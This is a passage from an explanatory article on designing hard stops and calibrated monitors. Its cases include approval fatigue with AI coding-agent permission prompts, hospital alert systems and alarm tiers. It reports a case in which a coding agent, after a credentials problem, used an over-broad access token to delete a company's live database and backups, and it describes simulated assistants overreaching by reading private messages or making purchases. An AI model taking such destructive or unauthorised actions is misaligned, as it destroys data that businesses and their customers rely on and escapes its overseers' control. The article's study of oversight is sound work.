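### Prompts in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic compares this figure with the 61% of proposed plans that users approve, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent proposes. But the difference is only a rough sign of inattention, because users may reject a plan that isn't what they wanted, whereas few care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

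Users' saved settings are better evidence that they want the prompts to go away. An allow-rule approves every command of a given type in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule that broad bypasses approval, although the user may have written it only to stop one repetitive prompt. In the newer mode, Anthropic sets aside the broadest rules so that commands can't skip the classifier.

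Developers' accounts fit these figures. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close review defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired.

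Being careful or knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review approval requests much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% versus 43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. The survey can't show what causes the association, but it gives designers little reason to expect that telling people about accidents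 will make them read prompts.

Users can also approve harmful actions because the prompt doesn't tell them enough, however carefully they read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. People post reports like these when something has gone wrong, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail overall.

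### Letting people write the rules in advance

If people are poor at judging actions one at a time, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, preregistering the main outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

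One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model referred doubtful actions | Wrote own rules |
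|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach that went ahead in total | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve every action. They also blocked less than the second group, though that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then approved most of the prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

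Why they approved more is unclear. Selection explains part of the difference, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive participants to answer. It can't explain all of it, since more overreach also went ahead in total. People may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk. Participants in this group saw 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

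Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and arguably helpful. But in the group that wrote rules, people who received the prompts approved 17 of 29 requests to permanently delete an old timesheet and 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. No real money or data was at stake, which probably made everyone more relaxed. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so designers can't treat that feeling as evidence that a permission system works.

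### Lapses that people do not notice

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people know when their oversight has failed. In preliminary interviews, some regular AI users said that only after something went visibly wrong had they realised they weren't checking properly. The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

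The programmers fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should come to zero. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Ineffective checking is a different failure from approval fatigue, and fewer prompts would not fix it.

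A visible failure may sharpen people's attention only briefly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had plainly failed, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern holds up, one justified stop on the packaging line would not keep the packers alert for the rest of the week.

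The programmers improved after seeing how their first three solutions had performed, catching 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this. Their confidence hardly changed, so asking how sure they were would have missed both the original problem and the improvement. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. On average, they rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they caught a hidden defect and 3.49 when they missed one, but the ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

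### Why the catch rates differ

Anthropic's testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's participants caught 60% of the overreach when they had to approve every action. The most obvious difference between the studies is how rare the bad actions were. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, so for someone who had already answered 50 harmless prompts, fewer than 2% of the prompts were dangerous. In Yan's experiment, at least 39% of the prompts were overreach. But people whose prompts were 70% overreach approved slightly more of it than people whose prompts were 39% overreach, even though the instructions had told the 70% group that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. Laboratory work on alarms would predict the opposite, with more suspicion where bad actions are common. Participants got no feedback on their decisions, so perhaps they had no way to learn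 how often the prompts mattered. None of Yan's groups faced bad actions as rare as those in Anthropic's study.

The evidence about how the information in a prompt affects people's decisions is more direct. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and varied only the information on the screen. Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but it had built the file from records the user had said not to share.

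| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 76% | 86% | 33 s |

Better information raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% when the share of harmful requests was fixed at half. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Organising those facts may have helped further, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. People also refused a few more harmless requests as the displays became fuller, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

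The tasks differed as well. Hossain's and Yan's participants only had to judge the agent's actions, and Yan described each action in plain language. Anthropic's testers got their prompts while coding, and the prompts showed commands. In Manzey's experiments, extra work brought back the tendency to ignore alarms when most were false, and the same may have happened with Anthropic's testers. No study has varied rarity, workload and information together, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the 14%.

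A designer has the most control over the information shown, but reading it takes time. In Hossain's experiment, people took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest display than with the short description. At the strict setting, the packaging camera stops the line about three times a week, so an extra 17 seconds of reading before each restart would add less than a minute a week. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would lose nearly half an hour daily, and would probably write an allow-rule instead.

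## Choosing which hazards justify a hard stop

Every false stop makes a monitor somewhat less credible, so a designer should reserve hard stops for hazards that no milder response can handle. Six questions help identify these hazards. Their order matters because if the early answers show that the harm is small or easy to fix, the designer rarely needs to ask the rest.

1. How severe would the harm be? The answer should describe the worst outcome that could realistically follow, not the worst that anyone can imagine.
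2. Can anyone undo it?
3. How much time remains to act? A warning is useful only if a person can respond before the harm happens.
4. Does a safe stopped state exist, meaning a condition in which the system can stay without danger? A conveyor has one, but an aircraft in flight does not.
5. What does the stop itself cost or endanger? This includes lost work, the risks of restarting, and harm to people who depend on whatever has stopped.
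6. Would a milder response do? The designer should judge this by how people respond to milder warnings in practice.

| | Hand near the packaging line's moving parts | Order for a dangerous pair of drugs | AI agent about to delete a live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Crushed or lost fingers | Bleeding that can kill | Loss of the records a business runs on |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Sometimes | Only from a working backup |
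| Time to act | Less than a second | Often hours, until the first dose | Seconds |
| Safe stopped state | Usually, once the line is still | Not always, as the patient may need the drug | Yes, if the stop comes before the command runs |
| Cost of a stop | A few minutes of packing | Possibly days without treatment | A delayed deletion, which is rarely urgent |
| Would something milder do? | No, a warning comes too late | Perhaps | Probably not |

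The packaging camera should stop the line for a hand, but not for everything it can detect. A loose glove on the belt might cause a jam that a packer can clear, so a warning light would be enough. The designer also has to check that the line is safe once stopped. If the line seals bags with a heated bar, a stop that leaves the bar closed could hold a trapped hand against it.

A case from April 2026 shows how little time there can be to stop an AI agent. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. This took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent had been working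 in a separate test environment. When it ran into a problem with login credentials, it used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required. The cloud provider's system didn't ask for confirmation. Some rental firms then couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

A hard stop before the deletion would have left the database intact and delayed nothing that anyone had requested. A confirmation prompt would have been milder, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous command they saw.

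Of the six answers, the one about undoing the harm is often the easiest to change. PocketOS kept its backups on the same storage volume as the database, and the newest remaining restore point was months old. With a day-old copy stored elsewhere, the company would have lost about a day of bookings, and a soft stop might have been enough. But a designer should try restoring from a backup before relying on it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes another case, in which an agent mistook a live database for a test one and the backups saved only part of the data.

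### Hard and soft stops in hospital ordering systems

The drug order is the hardest of the three cases because a patient whose prescription is blocked still has the infection or clot risk that the drug was meant to treat. Hospitals have studied such blocks for years, and their evidence mainly helps answer the last two questions, which are what a stop endangers and whether a milder response would be enough.

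*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of those that measured patients' health.

Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Three favoured the hard stop. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, found that the two kinds worked about equally well and that both worked better than no alert. No study compared the rates of adverse events. The review is therefore evidence that hard stops change what doctors do more than soft stops, but not that they are safer for patients.

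Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that staff disliked the stops and worked around them. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it contained hard stops. In another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the level that triggered the stop. In the third, doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this made the record inaccurate. False entries are arguably worse than open overrides, because other staff may rely on them and nobody can count them. Two other studies reported that users accepted the stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely they appeared.

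### A block that delayed treatment

The abandoned block on ordering warfarin together with an antibiotic shows that a hard stop can endanger the people it is meant to protect. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn about the combination.

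The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when a clinician in the other group would have been blocked. A person did call while there was time to act, but the calls rarely changed the order, so a designer can't assume that people will act just because they have time.

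The ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was fair to withhold it from the other group. Monthly checks then found four patients whom the block had probably or definitely affected. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it preventively. The other two had their warfarin delayed, one by a day and the other by three days. The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial.

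The blocks had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay of this kind. The block was justified only if it prevented enough serious bleeds, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear how many it prevented. Finding out would have required a review of the records of the patients who received both drugs. The block was most effective in its first three months and then steadily less so, although it still worked better than the phone calls at the end.

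Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. But the on-screen message listed an exception only for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic. Its instructions for anyone ordering warfarin were to discontinue the antibiotic first, which may help explain the delays in warfarin. A designer should therefore ask in advance who might need the blocked action, and give those people a way past the block that works within minutes. Hospital experts who grade drug interactions sometimes consider whether a patient could ever need both drugs, as well as how dangerous the combination is.

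### Newer evidence

Later reviews have not settled whether the benefits of such alerts outweigh the harms. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) examined 69 studies of hard, soft and passive alerts and found that 58 reported better prescribing. Randomised trials found an improvement less often (8 of 13) than before-and-after and time-series studies (50 of 56), which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate the benefit. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes. Seven of these found a benefit, and one found more infections after surgery, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a US government review, found that studies generally measured benefits and harms in different settings, which makes the net benefit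 hard to estimate.

One of the stronger trials in Bell's review tested whether doctors do better with alerts for only the worst hazards. Nine Dutch intensive care units limited their drug interaction alerts to high-risk combinations. After adjustment for other factors, doctors gave 12% fewer of those combinations than before. Four of the units had not used interaction alerts before, so part of the effect may come from adding alerts rather than from removing less important ones.

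Two American studies dealt with tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Laxatives also cause diarrhoea, and a sensitive test given to a patient taking them may detect bacteria that are doing no harm. *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed hospital that first warned doctors not to order the test for patients on laxatives. For six months, a physician contacted everyone who ignored the warning. The recorded infection rate did not change during this time, but it fell after the hospital blocked such orders completely.

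That result is less impressive than it looks, because the recorded rate depends on positive tests, and blocking tests lowers it even if just as many patients are ill. American hospitals also face financial penalties for high rates, which gives them a reason to prefer fewer tests. Sonia and colleagues do not report how many infections the block may have left undiagnosed.

A stop that the user can clear alone is really a soft stop, even if it is called a hard stop. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* (Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard stop" for a form on which the doctor only had to confirm that the patient had had at least three loose stools in a day without laxatives. The form reduced testing by an estimated 28%, but testing then rose by about 6% a month, a rate that would cancel the reduction in about six months.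 When the hospitals later required a specialist's approval for tests ordered more than three days after admission, overall testing fell by another 42%. These estimates are uncertain because the pandemic began in the middle of the study, but requiring another person's approval seems to have reduced testing more than the form did.

A soft stop can be enough if it is nearly always right. In *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support*, Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues (2026) studied alerts in Alberta, Canada, that appeared when a blood test would repeat a recent one or look for something an earlier result had already established. Clinicians could override the alerts but did so only 146 times out of 23,053. Each alert gave the date of the earlier test, if there was one, so clinicians could see why the new test was unnecessary. In an earlier study,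 clinicians followed an alert on one of the same tests only 24% of the time when it was triggered by previous negative results instead of protective ones. Weyant and colleagues acknowledge that the high acceptance in Alberta doesn't prove that people read the alerts.

The Alberta laboratories also cancelled 90,749 tests automatically, mostly because an earlier result had been positive. A hard stop is defensible for this minor hazard because a mistaken cancellation will usually require little more than another blood sample. The consequences could be worse for some patients, so the rules made exceptions for organ donors and for certain hepatitis B tests after a sexual assault.

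### Sorting alerts by severity

Hospitals and factories often sort alerts into levels so that people can tell which ones warn of serious danger. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a year of alerts at two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and used hard stops for the most severe, while the other did not distinguish alerts by severity.

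| | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

Doctors could not refuse a hard stop, so the 100% is unsurprising. The 34% is more informative because it means doctors overrode about two thirds of the warnings about the most dangerous combinations when those warnings looked like all the others.

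Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) puts the hard stops at only 0.2% of the alerts, about 64 in the year, or little more than one a week for the whole hospital. That is far too few to explain the higher overall acceptance there. Most of the difference must come from less severe alerts, perhaps because doctors took them more seriously once they looked different from trivial ones, or because the system required some action in response. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, since they were not randomly assigned to their systems.

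### How severity labels inflate

Sorting hazards helps only while the top label stays rare, and ratings tend to rise over time. Someone who rates a hazard too low may be blamed for an accident, but hardly anyone gets into trouble for rating one more hazard "high". People also tend to rate their own part of a plant without seeing how many hazards are rated "high" overall.

Poor organisation makes this worse. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' professional body, says plants without a clear written policy often assign priorities inconsistently. They may also give a fault and its effects separate alarms of similar priority, so a single fault looks like several urgent ones. At older plants, the original reason for a particular alarm is often unclear.

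The guidance suggests that about 80% of the alarms that sound should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If the high-priority share is much larger, either the plant is grossly unsafe or people have assigned the wrong priorities. In that case, the centre recommends reviewing the whole list, because changing priorities one alarm at a time can make the problem worse.

Real plants can be far from these figures. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, a bachelor's dissertation, analysed company alarm data and found that high priority was used five to six times as often, on average, as the standards allow. With a limit of 5%, that would make more than a quarter of the alarms high priority. Mislabelling may not be the only cause. Guy also found that frequently repeating alarms distort such measurements, so one faulty sensor with a high-priority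 label could raise the share by itself. A designer should therefore check the configured labels as well as the alarms that sounded.

Hard stops should be much rarer than the 5%, as they were in Paterno's hospital. The figures come from large process plants with central control rooms, and the guidance advises other industries to adapt them. Limits on the total number of alarms are a separate matter and depend on how many the responders can handle.

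### A four-level severity table

Each level in the table below has a test with a concrete answer, because a word like "serious" would make labels easier to inflate. A hazard's level is the first one from the top whose test gets a "yes". The tests cover only how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. The monitor's confidence that the hazard is present should not affect the level, because the threshold accounts for it.

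| Level | Test | Examples | Hard stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could one occurrence kill or permanently injure someone, or destroy something essential that nobody could restore? | A hand in the moving parts; a drug pair that can cause fatal bleeding; deletion of the only copy of customer records | Yes, if the answers to the other questions support it |
| High | Would putting it right take days or outside help? | A wrecked gearbox; a drug error that means extra days in hospital; deletion of a live database that staff can rebuild from a tested backup in two days | Only if a stop is cheap and quick to release |
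| Medium | Would it disrupt work today, but in a way the team could fix today? | A jammed carton; a prescription that needs correcting before the first dose; deletion of a test database that the team needs this afternoon | Rarely |
| Low | Could it wait until the next working day without loss? | A slightly dirty camera lens; a missing note that nobody needs today; unused temporary files | No |

For every hazard rated critical, the team should write down how the harm would happen and why nobody could undo it. The warfarin pair is critical because the bleeding can kill, but whether it gets a hard stop still depends on how quickly a doctor who needs both drugs can get the block released. The live database moves from critical to high once somebody has shown that the backup works.

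The IChemE guidance also recommends testing proposed changes against the alarms of the past month or year. The packaging team could likewise apply the table to last month's camera alerts. If a quarter of them come out as critical, the team should first check whether it rated gloves as though they were hands. If the ratings are right, the line needs better guards more than a better camera.

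## Turning a model's score into a probability

The decision to stop depends on how likely it is that the hazard is present, as well as how severe it is. Most models output a score between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100. A model can be very good at giving dangerous situations higher scores than harmless ones even if all of its scores are far too high, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of danger.

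In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied software that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. However high they set the cut-off, no more than half of the patients who reached it had sepsis, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

A score can also be the probability of something other than the problem the alert is meant to catch. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that learned from the records of heart-surgery patients what doctors usually do, and flagged unusual decisions. A score of 0.9 meant that a decision was very unusual for a patient in that condition, not that it had a 90% chance of being a mistake. Panels of three physicians judged 222 of the alerts,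 and the share they found useful rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for those scoring 0.8 or more. Physicians on the same panel often disagreed, with pairs giving the same answer 59% to 80% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked more of the high-scoring alerts, so a ward would probably see a lower overall share of useful alerts than the study's 55%.

### Comparing scores with what happened

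A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the situations it gives a 30% chance of danger are dangerous. To check this, a designer needs labelled cases, recorded situations where somebody has established whether the hazard was present. These must include situations the monitor did not flag, or the check will leave out the hazards it missed.

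Suppose the supplier of the packaging camera has a year of recordings from another factory, where the guards are worse and 1 situation in 100 is dangerous. People have labelled 50,000 situations, and the supplier groups them by score.

| Score | Average score | Situations | Dangerous | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 0.90 | 499 | 400 | 80% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
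| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 766 | 25 | 3.3% |
| Below 0.4 | 0.05 | 48,535 | 25 | 0.05% |

The camera's scores are consistently higher than the actual chance of danger, but by very different amounts. At this factory, a score of about 0.9 means an 80% chance of danger, while a score of about 0.7 means only 25%.

The supplier then fits a correction, a rule that turns each score into a probability. There are two common kinds. A logistic correction, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve:

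probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

The supplier chooses a and b so that the curve matches the labelled cases as closely as possible. With only two numbers to estimate, this can work with few hazards, but the probabilities will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and fits the closest staircase to the data. But it needs more cases, since a single step might depend on two or three hazards. The choice can differ from model to model. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) used a logistic correction for one detector of network attacks and an isotonic one for another.

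Neither correction makes the camera better at telling a hand from a glove, because neither ever moves a lower-scoring situation above a higher-scoring one.

The last step is to check the correction on held-out data, which was not used to fit it. The supplier should hold out whole shifts or recordings, because two images taken a second apart are nearly identical. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, did this for a system that detects vehicles hidden behind a corner using microphones on a car's roof. They split their recordings into five parts, fitted an isotonic correction on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency fell from 0.167 to 0.034.

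That average, the expected calibration error, can mislead when hazards are rare, because it weights each group of cases by its size and nearly all cases have low scores. Dutta and colleagues report an error of 0.05 for the sepsis model. A useless model that gave every patient a 0% risk would have a lower error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of the hospital visits involved sepsis. The designer should look separately at the groups with high scores, since those lead to stops.

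### Correcting for the base rate

The supplier's correction is right for a factory where 1 situation in 100 is dangerous. On the packaging line the figure is 1 in 1,000, and the same score means something different there. The adjustment uses odds, which are the probability that the hazard is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, before anyone looks at the score. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a dangerous situation is to get such a score than a harmless one. At the first factory, 80% of dangerous situations (400 of 500) and 0.2% of harmless ones (99 of 49,500) scored 0.8 or more, so the ratio is 400. The 80% and 0.2% are also the sensitivity and false-positive rate of the camera's strict setting.

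| | First factory | Packaging line |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Prior odds | 1 ÷ 99 | 1 ÷ 999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 400 | 400 |
| Posterior odds | 400 ÷ 99 = 4.04 | 400 ÷ 999 = 0.40 |
| Probability of danger | 4.04 ÷ 5.04 = 80% | 0.40 ÷ 1.40 = 29% |

A score of "0.9" on the packer's screen therefore means a 29% chance of danger. This equals the strict setting's predictive value because the two formulas are equivalent. It is also an average across stops, so a stop that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be real than one with a score of 0.99.

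A designer who has only the supplier's corrected probabilities can convert those too. A 25% probability is odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by the ratio of the two prior odds (99 ÷ 999, or about 0.1) gives odds of 0.033, or a probability of about 3%.

Real hazards can be this rare. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports on a model used to detect sepsis in children at eight New York emergency departments. Of 166,943 visits, 189 involved sepsis, or about 1 in 880. The model detected 36% of these cases. By the odds formula, an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 27, but only 3% of alerts were correct.

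### Moving a model to another site

The base-rate correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same at both sites, which requires hazards at one site to look like hazards at the other, and harmless situations to look like harmless situations. Evidence from hospitals shows that this assumption can fail badly.

The adult sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues studied comes from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software. Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well such a model ranks patients. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model's first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally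 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models generally performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own figures.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune with data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each health system, the study found the threshold score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

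| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. The first had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were true at the same sensitivity. But a hospital could not copy another's cut-off. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

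Correcting only for the base rate would have given the wrong probability at MetroHealth. Sepsis was rarer there than at Michigan, so the correction lowers Michigan's predictive value of 13% to about 6%, but the actual value was 20%. Patients without sepsis reached the cut-off much less often at MetroHealth, which made the likelihood ratio about four times as high as at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, and worse in specialist hospitals with more complicated patients. Each health system had also tuned its own copy, so the comparison is between four closely related models.

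The definition of the hazard can change the base rate even at one site. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and found it in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of them. A packaging team could face the same problem if one factory labels any hand inside the guard as dangerous and another counts only hands within reach of the moving parts.

Xu and Sankar tested the correction and the sound classifier separately. When they set the threshold and fitted the correction at four road junctions and used them at a fifth, the system detected 86% of hidden vehicles, down from 88%, with slightly fewer false alarms. When they instead retrained the classifier without any recordings from the fifth junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose from 107 to 282 an hour. At one junction it detected only one vehicle in six. The first result is weaker evidence of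 how the system would perform at a new site, because the classifier had already been trained on recordings from the junction where they tested the correction.

A designer should treat the base-rate correction as a first estimate for a new site and replace it with one based on local labelled cases as they come in.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

A probability helps a packer judge one stop, but the designer also needs to know how many false stops an hour to expect. When hazards are rare:

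false alarms per hour = judgements per hour × false-positive rate ÷ judgements per alarm

The last term is the average number of consecutive false judgements that merge into one alarm. At one judgement a second, the packaging camera's strict setting produces 288 false judgements a week. If a typical reflection lasted ten seconds, these would merge into about 29 stops.

Xu and Sankar set limits on the share of harmless moments their system could flag, then measured the alarms. The system produces a judgement every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour.

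| Limit on false-positive rate | False judgements an hour at the limit | False alarms an hour, as measured | Alarms behind the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 58 | 6 |
| 2% | 720 | 107 | 11 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 262 | 27 |

Even under the strictest limit, a driver would get nearly one false alarm a minute. The figures are very uncertain because the researchers had only 0.103 hours of audio without a hazard, a little over six minutes. One false alarm in that time works out to a rate of 9.7 an hour. For the 2% limit, the 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 false alarms an hour.

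The recordings also came from a stationary car. When the car was moving, the system detected only 29% of hidden vehicles at the 2% limit. To measure its false-alarm rate, a team should record many hours of ordinary, harmless operation, which is usually much easier than recording hazards.

### Confidence stated by language models

When the monitor is a language model, a designer can ask it how sure it is. Recent studies suggest that the answer needs the same checks as any other score.

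*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models on reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for monitoring because designers tend to need accurate probabilities most in hard cases.

Calibration also varies widely between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's models stated about 98% confidence in their most confident answers but were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's models were close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1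 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same generation, but one of Google's newer small models had the worst score.

The most extreme overconfidence comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. The model settled nine of the 87 problems that remained after they removed unsuitable ones, but its stated chances implied it would settle about 54.

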